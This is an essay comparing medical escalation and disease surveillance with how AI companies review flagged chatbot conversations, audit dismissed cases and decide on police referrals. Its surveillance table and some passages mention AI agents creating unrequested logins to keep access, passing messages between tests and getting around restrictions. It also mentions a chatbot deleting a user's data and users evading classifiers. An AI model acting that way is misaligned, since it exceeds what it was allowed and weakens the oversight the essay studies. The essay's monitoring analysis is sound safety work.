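People can use a route only if they know about it. In a survey of 2,047 people in September 2025, 32 percent had heard of Martha's Rule, and people with higher education were four times as likely to know about it as others. The staff whose decisions the route exists to challenge can also limit who learns about it. Déom and colleagues found three studies in which staff chose whom to tell, based partly on who seemed likely to use the route inappropriately.

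Many patients who know about such a route hesitate to use it. In 16 of the studies, patients and families described anxiety, powerlessness or frustration about speaking up, and their worries included damaging their relationship with the people caring for them. Some preferred to ask a nurse to escalate for them, which feels less confrontational but relies on the same chain of staff that may already have failed. An employee who raises a concern through a manager is in a similar position.

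### Jess's Rule

Martha's Rule depends on someone objecting, but under Jess's Rule a repeated visit prompts a second look. The rule is named after Jessica Brady, who died at 27, and its slogan is "three strikes and we rethink". NHS England's *Letter* (2025) encourages GPs to re-evaluate a patient who comes a third time with the same symptom or concern, particularly if the symptom is getting worse or still has no confirmed diagnosis. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reports that the rethink can include a full review of the patient's records, a colleague's opinion and a referral.

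Young adults may gain most, because cancer is rare at their age and a GP has good reason to suspect something else first. Newswav's *All GP surgeries in England to advertise Jess’s Rule* cites research in which half of 16- to 24-year-olds with cancer needed at least three contacts with their GP surgery before diagnosis, compared with one in five patients of all ages.

The third visit can justify an urgent referral even if no single visit looked alarming. Suppose a patient has a 0.5 percent chance of cancer at the first visit, and that a symptom is three times as likely to persist until the next visit if its cause is cancer. Two returns multiply the odds of cancer by nine, from 1:199 to 9:199. That is a probability of 4.3 percent, which is above England's 3 percent threshold for urgent referral. Real returns are weaker evidence than this, because anxious patients also come back.

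The rule is only a prompt, and the GP who rethinks the symptom may be the same one who dismissed it twice. The rule's effect will be hard to measure because NHS England's *Jess's Rule* guidance builds on doctors' existing duty to assess patients adequately, and many practices already did something similar in complex cases.

An AI company could adopt a stricter version with little extra work. When reviewers have dismissed two flags on an account, software could send the third to a different reviewer, who reads all three conversations and gives an opinion before seeing why colleagues dismissed the first two flags. The count should carry over between a person's linked accounts, or a banned user who opened a new one would start again at zero.

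### Who can reopen an AI case

| Route | Who may use it | What it can reopen |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to OpenAI | A user whom the company has penalised | The penalty |
| Escalation inside the company | Staff who know about the case | Any dismissal, if someone more senior agrees |
| California's SB 53 | Employees who work on the most serious safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law |
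| EU whistleblower rules | Employees, contractors and others with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act |

**User appeals.** OpenAI lets users contest its enforcement decisions and reviews each appeal. This protects people whom the company wrongly banned. It doesn't correct a wrongly dismissed threat, because the user who made the threat has no reason to appeal and the person in danger doesn't know about the dismissal. In April 2026 OpenAI also announced that adults would be able to name a trusted contact to be notified if they might need support. The contact would hear only about cases that the company had already decided to act on, so this doesn't bypass the first line either.

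Family members at the bedside make 72 percent of the calls under Martha's Rule, and chatbots have no close counterpart to them. A worried relative can phone the police but has usually not seen the conversations.

Staff escalation lets a reviewer who disagrees with a manager take the case higher. This helps when the manager is blocking the case, but not when the people at the top made the decision.

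California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most powerful AI models to punish certain employees for reporting a concern to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to investigate. It protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously, update them every month, and show the reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company must withhold it from that person.

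The EU's rules protect more kinds of people. Its whistleblower directive covers employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff, and lets them report to a public authority without first telling the company. The authority normally has to acknowledge the report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the act.

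### Would a bypass have changed OpenAI's decision?

In June 2025, staff who wanted to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge account had already taken the case to OpenAI's leaders, so they had no ordinary internal route left. An appeal could only have helped the user get her account back.

The whistleblower laws would probably not have helped, even if they had all been in force then. The attack had too few victims to count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. That law also covers only certain ways a powerful model could contribute to such a disaster, and it may not protect an employee who reviews violent chats. EU protection depends on a breach of EU law, and deciding not to call the Canadian police does not obviously breach it. Neither law gives an employee a clear right to give a user's private messages to a foreign police force.

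These laws are also too slow for a threat of violence, which may need a decision the same day. They suit cases where a company hides a dangerous practice for months. The quarterly report to directors could reveal a pattern of refused referrals, but perhaps only after one of the users had attacked someone.

Under Martha's Rule, the call goes to a different team that can examine the patient at once. A comparable route for AI cases would let an investigator send a refused referral to a duty reviewer outside the chain of command, with the power to contact the police without the leaders' approval. The reviewer could work for an independent body of the kind some people in the debate over police referrals have proposed.

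The bypass route should lead to another review, not directly to the police. Suppose 12 employees read a harmless conversation, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of wrongly thinking it justifies a police referral. If any one of them could make the referral alone, the chance of a needless police visit would be 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22 percent. Martha's Rule has a similar safeguard, since a frightened parent's call brings an expert to the bedside but does not itself move the child to intensive care.

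Even this route might have failed in June 2025, because the outside reviewer would have read the same chats and might have agreed with OpenAI's leaders. But the people making the decision would not also have had to consider the company's interests.

### How many dismissed cases to read

Bypass routes catch only the mistakes that somebody notices. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 10 million exchanges a day, nobody sees those the software dismisses, so the company has to look for the ones it wrongly dismissed.

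The obvious method is to read a random sample. The table shows how large the sample must be at each tier to contain one serious exchange on average, and how long it would take to read at five minutes per exchange. The last row assumes that human reviewers wrongly dismiss 5 percent of the serious exchanges they receive.

| Dismissed by | Dismissed a day | Serious ones among them | Sample needed | Reading time |
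|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one | 9,000,000 | 5 | 1,800,000 | 150,000 hours |
| Stage two | About 999,000 | 9.5 | About 105,000 | About 8,800 hours |
| Human reviewers | About 1,000 | 4.3 | About 235 | About 20 hours |

An hour of auditing stage two's rejects turns up 17 times as many misses as an hour of auditing stage one's, because stage one has already removed most of the harmless exchanges. Auditing the reviewers' dismissals turns up even more, by a factor of nearly 450. A company with little time for audits should therefore start with the cases that people closed, then move to stage two's rejects and finally to stage one's.

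Decisions by company leaders are the easiest to audit. A company that makes a few hundred police referrals a year probably rejects few enough proposed referrals for an outside auditor to read every case.

Software can reduce the amount people must read to audit the lower tiers. If the company ran stage two on 1.8 million exchanges that stage one had dismissed, stage two would flag about 1,800 harmless exchanges and, on average, 0.9 serious ones. People could read the flagged exchanges in about 150 hours, while reading all 1.8 million would take about 150,000. But the audit would miss anything that gets past both programs, and an attacker who has found a way past one may well get past the other.

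### What an empty sample proves

Most audits of this kind will find no serious exchanges. A sample large enough to contain one on average still has about a one-in-three chance of containing none. If a random sample of *n* cases contains no serious ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, an estimate statisticians call the *rule of three*.

If the true rate is *p*, the chance that one randomly chosen case is harmless is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* are harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The rule looks for the rate at which an empty sample would happen only 5 percent of the time:

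(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to *e*^(−*np*), and *e*^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05. So *np* is about 3, and *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*.

Suppose the company reads 10,000 of stage one's rejects, which takes more than 800 hours, and finds nothing serious. The rate of serious exchanges among the rejects could still be 3 in 10,000. With 9 million exchanges dismissed a day, that would be 2,700 misses a day, or 27 times the number of serious exchanges in the example. To show that stage one misses no more than five a day, the company would need to read 5.4 million rejects and find nothing serious.

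The rule works better for the top tier. If an auditor reads 300 of the reviewers' dismissals and agrees with every one, the reviewers are wrongly closing at most about 1 percent of the cases they dismiss, or ten a day. Both calculations assume that the auditor recognises every serious case. If the auditor spots only four in five, the limit rises by a quarter, from 3 ÷ *n* to 3 ÷ (0.8 × *n*).

### Better places to look

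The classifiers score each exchange, and a serious exchange that stage one misses is more likely to fall just below the cut-off than far below it. Suppose two of the five daily misses are among the 100,000 highest-scoring exchanges that stage one dismissed. Running stage two on all 100,000 would add a tenth to its workload. It would flag about 100 harmless exchanges and, on average, 1.8 serious ones. People could read all the flagged exchanges in less than nine hours.

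This search fails when the score is wrong, as when Google's simple probe gave low scores to attacks in very long inputs, so a company also needs to sample low-scoring exchanges at random. If it checks one in ten exchanges near the cut-off and one in 1,000 of the rest, it can estimate the total number of misses by counting each miss it finds near the cut-off as ten and each of the others as 1,000.

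Staff can write test conversations that contain serious threats, insert them into the stream and count how many reach a human reviewer. Because the company knows how many it planted, it can measure the cascade's sensitivity even though real threats are rare. If 171 of 200 planted cases reach a reviewer, the sensitivity is 85.5 percent, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. The same cases can then test whether reviewers escalate them, as long as someone intercepts each one before it leads to a real police visit.

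The result of a test with planted cases applies only to the kinds of case that staff thought of. An invented threat may also be clearer than a real one, because a real user may spread a threat over weeks, between questions about homework. Staff can make the test harder by copying the structure of real cases that the system missed. Reviewers should not be able to recognize a planted case by its format.

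Health services can identify patients whose cancer was found only when they arrived at a hospital as an emergency, then search their GP records for earlier warning signs. The English study used a related method when it checked which patients with warning signs had cancer within a year.

An AI company can do the same after an arrest, a lawsuit or a news report. It would collect everything the person wrote and find the tier at which each worrying exchange stopped. If the stage-one software dismissed an exchange, the company has to retrain that software. If a reviewer closed it after two minutes, the company may need more reviewers. One traced case can also provide dozens of examples of a kind of conversation the software does not recognise.

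The method cannot give a rate of misses, since the company hears about only some of the harm. It also requires old conversations, and keeping everyone's messages for years in case one user commits a crime is a serious intrusion on privacy. Keeping only flagged conversations longer would reduce that intrusion, but the company would lose the exchanges that stage one dismissed, which are the ones the method needs.

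### Signs of user distress

Hospitals already use unease as a signal alongside measurements. The paper *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need to escalate care as well as other bedside observations* cites a Dutch score based on nurses' worry that has improved the identification of patients at risk of critical illness.

The daily question about how patients feel works in a similar way. Among the acute deterioration calls in NHS England's data where staff had asked this question, the answer prompted 24 percent. Four in five of those calls led to a transfer or another change in treatment.

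OpenAI has tested whether users' reactions can reveal faults in its models. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models searched past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood worsened. The models then checked whether something ChatGPT did might have caused the change, quoted the evidence and grouped similar faults together. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave.

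Some of the faults would have been hard to find any other way. One user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, but the wording could have meant either some cells or whole rows. Without asking which, ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, and the user reported losing all their data. The code looked reasonable until the user ran it. In another conversation, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, which may have been part of a romance scam. The search found it by luck, because it misclassified the distress in the message as the user's own.

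A doubling is a modest gain, because if one conversation in 1,000 contained a violation, an auditor would still have to read about 500 of the gloomier ones to find one, although software can do most of that reading. Sheahan does not give the underlying rate or the share of all violations that the search finds. The search also covers only users whose settings let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. In a separate test with known answers, more capable models were better at finding real faults without false alarms and at judging how serious those faults were.

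The bigger limitation is that someone who gets useful help planning an attack has no reason to become upset with the chatbot. Distress is therefore a better guide to harm that a model does to its users than to harm that users intend to do to others, and a company still needs the other methods to detect the latter.

Using several search methods also makes it possible to estimate roughly how many misses remain. Suppose a search near the threshold finds 40 missed cases in a month, a search based on distress finds 30, and 12 cases appear in both. The distress search found 12 of the 40, or 30 percent. If its 30 cases are also 30 percent of all misses, the total is about 100. The two searches together found 58 different cases, so about 42 remain undiscovered. If both searches tend to find the same easy cases, this estimate is too low.

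## Where the comparison with medicine fails

When a GP wrongly sends a patient home, the patient is still ill, still wants help and can come back, so medical gatekeeping does less damage than one would expect from its error rates. An AI company that wrongly dismisses a case often can't rely on any of these conditions. But it has some advantages that doctors lack, mainly because software can easily re-examine old cases.

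### Patients who come back

Suppose a GP has a 60 percent chance of spotting an illness at each visit, and each visit is independent of the others. The GP misses the illness at one visit 40 percent of the time, and at three visits in a row

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or 6.4 percent of the time.

A classifier that catches 60 percent of serious messages will miss the other 40 percent however many times users resend them, because it calculates the same score for the same message each time.

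This argument overstates the difference, because doctors repeat their errors too. A GP who has blamed a patient's back pain on gardening may well do so again, and some cancers are hard for any doctor to suspect. Suppose half the patients have obvious symptoms, and a GP spots the illness in 90 percent of them, while the other half have vague symptoms, and a GP spots it in 30 percent. GPs still spot 60 percent of cases at the first visit, but repeated visits help less.

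| Still missed after | Independent visits | Half obvious, half vague | Fixed classifier, same content |
|---|---|---|---|
| One visit | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Two visits | 16% | 25% | 40% |
| Three visits | 6.4% | 17% | 40% |

After three visits, almost all the patients whom the GP has still missed have the vague form.

In English data, repeat visits are much more common in some groups than in others. The charity Macmillan Cancer Support reports from a 2025 survey that 18 percent of cancer patients who sought help for symptoms spoke to their GP practice at least three times before diagnosis. Among Black patients, the share was 29 percent. If every visit had the same independent chance of leading to a diagnosis, that chance would be about 58 percent for patients overall and 46 percent for Black patients.

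The number of GP visits before diagnosis also varies with the type of cancer. Abel, Mendonca and colleagues (2017), in *Emergency diagnosis of cancer and previous general practice consultations*, used a national survey to study English patients from 2010 whose cancer was diagnosed in an emergency. Of the 3,298 who had already seen a GP about it, 41 percent had done so at least three times. The share was 56 percent for multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer with vague early symptoms, and 28 percent for leukaemia, which a routine blood test can reveal. *Factors influencing cancer patients' experiences of care* summarises another analysis of the same survey, which found similar differences among cancer patients in general. Some repeat visits are not mistakes, because patients also return to discuss test results.

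A GP has more information at a third visit than at the first, because the illness may have progressed and the patient may mention something new. A different doctor may also be on duty. A company can imitate this by scoring a user's whole history instead of only the latest message, and by sending later flags to a different program. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate language model tend to make different mistakes, so combining them restores some independence between checks. If the first program misses 40 percent of cases and the second catches 60 percent of those, 16 percent are still missed. If the two programs have similar weaknesses and the second catches only 20 percent of the first one's misses, 32 percent are still missed.

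Repetition can also work against the company, because a user who wants a forbidden answer needs only one attempt to succeed. If each reworded attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting past the checks, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 64 percent. But about 19 of those attempts would be blocked, and a company that counts blocked attempts by account would have strong evidence of persistence. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan to use this kind of count to pause accounts after several chats that fixate on violence.

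### Users who hide

Medicine mostly deals with people who want a doctor to find out what is wrong, but some chatbot users try to avoid detection. After OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, she opened another. OpenAI already had a system for recognising banned users who return, but O'Leary told the Canadian government that the company found the second account only after Van Rootselaar was publicly named as the shooter. OpenAI then gave the account to the police.

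It is unclear whether OpenAI's software ever flagged the second account. In *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), Mark Follman, the Mother Jones journalist who reviewed large parts of the chats in both accounts, says he asked OpenAI whether its systems had flagged the second account and, if so, what the company did. OpenAI declined to answer. Bond reports that OpenAI has said it was not aware of the account before the shooting, but its software could have flagged the account without anyone linking it to the banned user.

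The remedy depends on the answer. If the software never flagged the account, OpenAI needs better detection of violent content. If it did flag the account, but a program or a reviewer dismissed the case as a first offence, OpenAI needs a better way to connect accounts. A reviewer who sees only the second account might put the risk of an attack at 1 percent. If dangerous users are ten times as likely as others to have an earlier ban for violence, learning of the ban raises the odds from 1:99 to 10:99, a risk of about 9 percent. That could be enough to change whether OpenAI refers the case to the police.

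Linking accounts has drawbacks for everyone else. The company has to collect and compare details such as devices, phone numbers and payment cards, and a shared family computer could connect a banned teenager to his sister. The company should therefore review a suspected link before it bans another account.

Secrecy is also more useful to an AI company than to a health service. England can publish the symptoms that justify an urgent cancer referral because a tumour doesn't change in response, but a user who knows which statements lead to a police referral can avoid making them. OpenAI therefore has a reason to keep some of its criteria private, though outsiders then can't judge whether those criteria are sensible. An independent auditor could examine them in confidence.

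Some patients hide things from doctors too. People addicted to painkillers may visit several doctors without telling any of them about the others, and American states keep prescription databases partly to detect this. AI companies could share information about dangerous users in a similar way, though a wrong entry would then affect someone on every chatbot whose maker relied on it.

Many other patients don't seek help in time. Abel and colleagues found that 29 percent of the emergency patients had not seen a GP about the illness. Among those aged 85 or over, the figure was 44 percent. It was 35 percent in the most deprived fifth of areas, compared with 25 percent in the least deprived. Some of these patients had little warning, for example because a brain tumour caused a sudden seizure. Others may have feared a cancer diagnosis or had trouble getting an appointment. An AI company that scans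 every message can detect people who would never ask for help, as long as they keep using its product.

### Victims outside the conversation

In ordinary medicine, the person at risk from a missed case is the patient, but with chatbots it is often someone who has never seen the conversation. In the Brazilian case that OpenAI cited as evidence that referrals work, the person at risk was allegedly the user's eight-year-old son.

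Victims may not know that a chatbot played a part. Sophia (2026) reports that a group of ChatGPT accounts produced adverts and other text for a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. The service pressured them to make large payments, and OpenAI estimated that it probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. A victim might complain to his bank or the police but would have no reason to contact OpenAI.

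The complaints a company receives therefore come mostly from users who have lost their accounts, because people endangered by a dismissed case don't know about it. Managers who judge their reviewers by complaints will see only the harm done by acting too readily, and will tend to raise the threshold even if the reviewers are already missing serious threats.

Doctors sometimes have to protect people other than the patient. They may have to report a child's suspicious injuries, or deal with a patient who keeps driving despite seizures. Laws and professional rules set out when doctors should break confidentiality, so they don't have to wait for the child or other drivers to complain. These exceptions are a better guide to handling violent threats than the rules for referring a patient with a cough.

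A company could build the same idea into its review form. Before closing a case, the reviewer would have to write down who might get hurt and whether anyone could warn them. The company could also give banks and police a way to send it evidence from victims, such as the text of a fraudulent advert. It could then search for the accounts that produced the text.

### Treating a case or only sorting it

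A GP treats most patients without referring them. Even when the GP misses a patient's cancer, the patient may leave with a blood test ordered or an appointment in two weeks. A program that only sorts messages gives the cases it dismisses no treatment, tests or follow-up.

The chatbot itself can do some of what a GP does. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT shows people in distress local crisis services and encourages them to contact a professional or someone they trust. In the most serious cases it tells them to seek emergency help. In November 2026 the company added ways to interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help, which it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

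A GP often learns whether a treatment worked, because the patient comes back or the test results arrive. When a user closes a chat, the company can't tell from that whether they called a crisis line or moved to another chatbot. It could at least check whether users return to the same subject within a few weeks and compare them with similar users from before the feature existed. Rijo reports that OpenAI's first Community Safety Report is supposed to cover how well its safeguards work, so some results may appear in early 2027.

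Other measures don't require sorting users by intent. Under the changes OpenAI announced in October 2026, ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks. It will also give teenagers less practical information about weapons, even if they show no sign of violent intent. Adding fluoride to a city's water is a similar public health measure, because it protects teeth without a dentist deciding who needs it. OpenAI's measures also reach users whom a classifier would miss, but they give historians and other harmless users less information too. The rule for teenagers still requires OpenAI to sort users by estimated age.

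GPs may also know a patient well enough to notice a change. A question about poisons is less worrying from a user who has spent two years drafting crime novels than from one who has only ever asked for recipes and has just described a bitter divorce. A classifier that scores each exchange separately gives both questions the same score.

OpenAI's reviewers can look at a user's behaviour over time, but only after software has flagged something. Software could compare each user's current behaviour with their past behaviour earlier in the process. But familiarity can mislead. A GP who has treated someone's anxiety for ten years may wrongly attribute a new symptom to it, and a user could deliberately build up a harmless history.

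### One setting for every case

If one of 1,000 GPs becomes careless, the patients of the other 999 are unaffected, but when a company changes a classifier's threshold, the new threshold applies to every user's messages at once. In the earlier example with 100 serious exchanges a day, lowering the first stage's sensitivity from 95 to 85 percent would immediately add ten misses a day.

A weakness in a single classifier is also more useful to someone who finds it than a weakness in one GP. A patient who discovers that a GP prescribes sleeping pills too easily can exploit only that GP, but a method that defeats a company's classifier works in every account until the company fixes the weakness.

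Differences between doctors also help researchers. The English study of 215,284 cancer patients could link frequent urgent referral to lower death rates only because practices used different thresholds and so referred at very different rates.

A company has to create such comparisons deliberately, for example by applying a new setting to 5 percent of its traffic before extending it to the rest. But serious cases are so rare that results would come slowly. In the earlier example, that 5 percent would contain about five serious exchanges a day. If the new setting cut the cascade's overall sensitivity from 85.5 to 75 percent, the number caught would fall from about 4.3 to 3.75 a day, and staff would need roughly two months to distinguish the fall from chance.

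Staff can compare the old and new settings faster by running both on the same set of invented threats, or by running both on live traffic and reading only the exchanges where the results differ. Neither method requires leaving real users unprotected during the test.

Uniformity also has advantages. Two patients with the same symptoms can get different answers from different doctors, and the rate of under-triage varied threefold among the Californian hospitals. A single classifier gives identical messages the same score, and once a company corrects a fault, the correction reaches everyone. A medical guideline spreads more slowly, because thousands of doctors have to learn and decide to follow it.

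Identical treatment isn't always fair, however. If a classifier wrongly flags one group's slang as threats, it will do so in every conversation. Bias among nurses or doctors varies from person to person, so a patient may be treated more fairly by someone else. The company therefore needs to compare error rates between languages and groups of users before it changes a setting for everyone.

### Who pays for a referral

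Doctors have conflicts of interest as well. In the 1990s, some American health insurers held back part of a GP's pay and returned it only if the cost of referrals stayed low. Some English practices had budgets for planned hospital treatment and could spend any savings on other things. Both arrangements gave GPs a financial reason not to refer patients.

A company that reports an AI incident is often describing a failure of its own product, whereas a GP who refers a patient with a tumour isn't admitting a mistake, because the GP didn't cause the tumour. Some flagged conversations also show a product failure. If a chatbot gave a user advice on an attack, the record that would help the police could also help the victims' lawyers sue the company.

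A closer medical comparison is therefore a hospital that reports its own errors. The NHS's incident database contains few reports about Advice and Guidance, which suggests that hospitals report too few of their errors. An incident office should expect companies to under-report too, even if most of their staff are honest.

Doctors also have a personal duty that limits the influence of money. In Britain the General Medical Council, which licenses doctors, expects them to put patients' care first and to speak up if they think patients are at risk. It can remove a doctor's licence, and having followed a hospital manager's order is a poor defence. Reviewers at an AI company have no comparable licence. The OpenAI employees who wanted to alert the police in June 2025 had to persuade the company's leaders, and they failed.

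A similar duty for senior investigators would give them a reason to insist and some protection if they did, but it could also make them too cautious. Some doctors order needless tests because they fear a lawsuit over a missed illness. An investigator who could lose a licence over a missed attack, but faced no penalty for a needless police visit, would have a strong incentive to refer almost anyone to the police.

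The duty would work better if investigators had to report serious doubts to an independent assessor, who would also consider the harm a police visit could do. Companies could support this by not tying reviewers' pay to the number of cases they escalate or close. Investigators would also need protection when a reasonable decision turns out badly, because otherwise their own interests and the company's would distort their decisions.

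### Harm spread across many minor cases

Referral works one case at a time, so it can fail even if the first line judges every case correctly. Suppose contaminated salad gives 40 people food poisoning, and they go to 30 different surgeries. Each GP sees one or two people with an upset stomach and rightly sends them home to rest, but no GP can tell that there is an outbreak.

Health authorities find such outbreaks by counting cases. *Notifiable-disease surveillance* starts with a legal list of diseases, such as measles and cholera. In England, a doctor who suspects one of them must tell the local authorities within three days, or within 24 hours if the case is urgent, without waiting for a laboratory to confirm it. Officials group the reports by place and date and compare the counts with the usual number.

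*Syndromic surveillance* counts symptoms before anyone has made a diagnosis. In England, for example, officials track why people call the health service's phone line or go to an emergency department. A sudden rise in calls about vomiting can reveal an outbreak days before laboratories identify its cause. Symptoms are less precise than diagnoses, but they can also reveal a disease that is not on any list.

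A simple alarm shows how the counting works. If independent events happen 40 times a week on average, the weekly count typically varies by about the square root of 40, or 6.3. An alarm set three times that distance above the average goes off at

40 + 3 × 6.3 ≈ 59

so a count of 60 or more calls for an investigation.

Suppose ChatGPT users normally file 40 reports a week of losing data after following its instructions. Most reports concern a few lost spreadsheet rows, and a reviewer would close each one. After a model update, the count rises to 70. Use also grew by 10 percent, which raises the expected count to 44 and the alarm level to about 64, but 70 still exceeds it. Somebody should check whether the new model writes destructive code more often, even though no single report would justify an investigation.

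Tracking more counts produces more false alarms. If a company tracked 1,000 kinds of complaint, chance alone would set off about two alarms a week at this level, and nearly 30 a week if the threshold were only twice the typical variation. The true numbers would be higher because real complaints come in bursts, for example after a news story.

An AI version of disease surveillance could require companies to count certain events every time they happen, as with notifiable diseases, and to look for unusual rises in vaguer signals, as with symptoms.

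| What to count | Closest medical model | What a rise could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Agents creating logins that nobody requested | Notifiable disease | A new model has learned to keep its access |
| Agents in separate tests exchanging messages | Notifiable disease | The barriers between tests are failing |
| Models getting around a restriction | Notifiable disease | Training has rewarded finishing a task at any cost |
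| Users reporting lost data | Syndromic | An update has made the model careless |
| New accounts requesting nearly identical adverts or posts | Syndromic | One group is running a scam or a propaganda campaign |
| Chats that end because of violence | Syndromic | A recent attack has inspired imitators |

The first two rows resemble events people have already noticed one at a time. A state incident office that received only the pharmacy bookkeeper's report might close it, but a count of unrequested logins across all customers could show that the agent had started doing this everywhere. Likewise, a rule to record every exchange between agents would have worked in May even though OpenAI's staff didn't see why the messages mattered.

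Raw counts can mislead when use is growing, so the company should also report rates, such as unrequested logins per million agent tasks. It should break them down by model version, country and language, because a fault that affects only Portuguese speakers may disappear in a worldwide average.

Each event also needs a clear definition. Child-safety reporting already resembles notifiable-disease reporting, since American law specifies what companies must report and a national center collects the reports. But when OpenAI explained its figures for the first half of 2025, it warned that it may send several reports about one user or piece of content, and that the total includes follow-up reports. The 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 are therefore not a count of offenders or children. The center also passes reports to the police as individual cases, which is a different job from looking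 for trends.

A company can mistake a change in its own methods for a change in the world. If it lowers a threshold, it will flag more users even if their behavior stays the same. If OpenAI's next count of police referrals is higher than the one for July to September 2026, the cause could be more threats, more users or a greater willingness to refer. To tell these apart, the company could keep running its old settings on a fixed share of its traffic.

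Investigators can sometimes find a pattern without counting. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with some AI-generated social media posts and led to a group of ChatGPT accounts. The accounts promoted a supposed community of experts in Israel, whose website contained copied academic work and an index that portrayed Russia favourably. The campaign seems to have reached few people. A reviewer who saw a single post praising the community would have had little reason to escalate it, and investigators had to look across many accounts to recognise the campaign.

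No single company can see all misuse, because a scammer may use one chatbot for adverts and another for messages. OpenAI said in its November announcement on child safety that fighting online predators requires coordination between many organisations. A public body could add up the companies' counts, as health authorities add up reports from doctors' surgeries. Present incident laws would provide little of the data it needs, since they mostly require written reports on severe events, while surveillance requires short, frequent counts of minor ones. Software could produce these counts automatically.

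Surveillance can't replace referral. Forty chats about school shootings may be a sign of a wave of imitation, but they don't show which user has a gun. Surveillance also requires companies to analyse the conversations of many harmless people, although they would need to share only totals. A company therefore needs both systems, and people should reread individual closed cases when a count rises unusually.

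### Second opinions and old cases

AI companies can examine what happened in much more detail than doctors can. A GP writes down only what seems worth recording, and may leave out a remark that would later have seemed important. A chat log contains every word, and an agent's log can contain every action. The log doesn't show what the user did offline or in another company's chatbot, but a second reviewer can work from the same evidence as the first.

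Second opinions are also easier to get than in medicine. A patient may wait weeks to see another doctor, while a company can have a different program check every case its reviewers dismiss. In the earlier example, human reviewers dismissed about 1,000 cases a day, including 4.3 serious ones on average. Suppose the program flags 60 percent of the serious cases and 5 percent of the harmless ones. People would then reread about 53 cases, which would take less than four and a half hours, and find an average of 2.6 serious ones. They would find fewer if the program tends to make the same mistakes as the reviewers.

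The advantage is greatest when a threshold changes. After England lowered its threshold for urgent cancer referral from about 5 to 3 percent in 2015, GPs could apply the new figure only to patients they saw from then on. A patient with a 4 percent risk whom a GP had sent home a year earlier benefited only if she came back. Hospitals sometimes recall former patients, but they have to find and examine each one again.

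An AI company can apply a new threshold to every old case it has kept. Reviewers who dismiss 1,000 cases a day close 365,000 a year. If software found that 1 percent of those might meet a lower threshold, people could reread the 3,650 cases in about 300 hours. OpenAI says Van Rootselaar's first account would meet its new criteria for a police referral. Other accounts that it decided not to refer under the old criteria might also qualify.

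Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to check previously flagged cases. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that, according to Solomon, chief executive Sam Altman agreed to apply the new standards retroactively, which would mean reviewing those cases for possible police referrals. O'Leary's letter does not list this among the company's commitments, and OpenAI's April post on community safety does not mention it. Neither OpenAI nor any other AI company appears to have announced completing such a review. The nearest example is Anthropic's search of 481 million old test records, but that was a search for unauthorised actions by its own models, not threats by users.

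A company that reviews its past cases may find one it should have referred before someone was hurt, and lawyers could use that finding against it. This gives the company a reason not to review them. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring a review whenever a company lowers its threshold for referral, so that no company has to volunteer.

Old cases also need a fresh estimate of risk. Suppose a user had a 5 percent chance of planning an attack a year ago, and 80 percent of people who plan one would have carried it out by now. If the company would have heard about an attack and has heard of none, the remaining risk is

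(0.05 × 0.2) ÷ (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2) = 0.0104, or about 1 percent.

Sending the police a year of old cases at their original ratings would therefore lead to many needless visits. Reviewers should first check what each user has written since, starting with the most recent cases. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after her ban, so a review within the first few months could still have come in time.

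A company that corrects its standards should also recheck the people it punished wrongly. In the forum post *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a user quotes what they describe as a reply from OpenAI's support staff. It says that staff can't reopen a final appeal decision, even if the company reviewed the appeal before "a broader fix was in place". If this unconfirmed quotation is accurate, some users have remained banned because of a fault that OpenAI has since fixed, although rerunning the corrected check on their accounts would take little effort.
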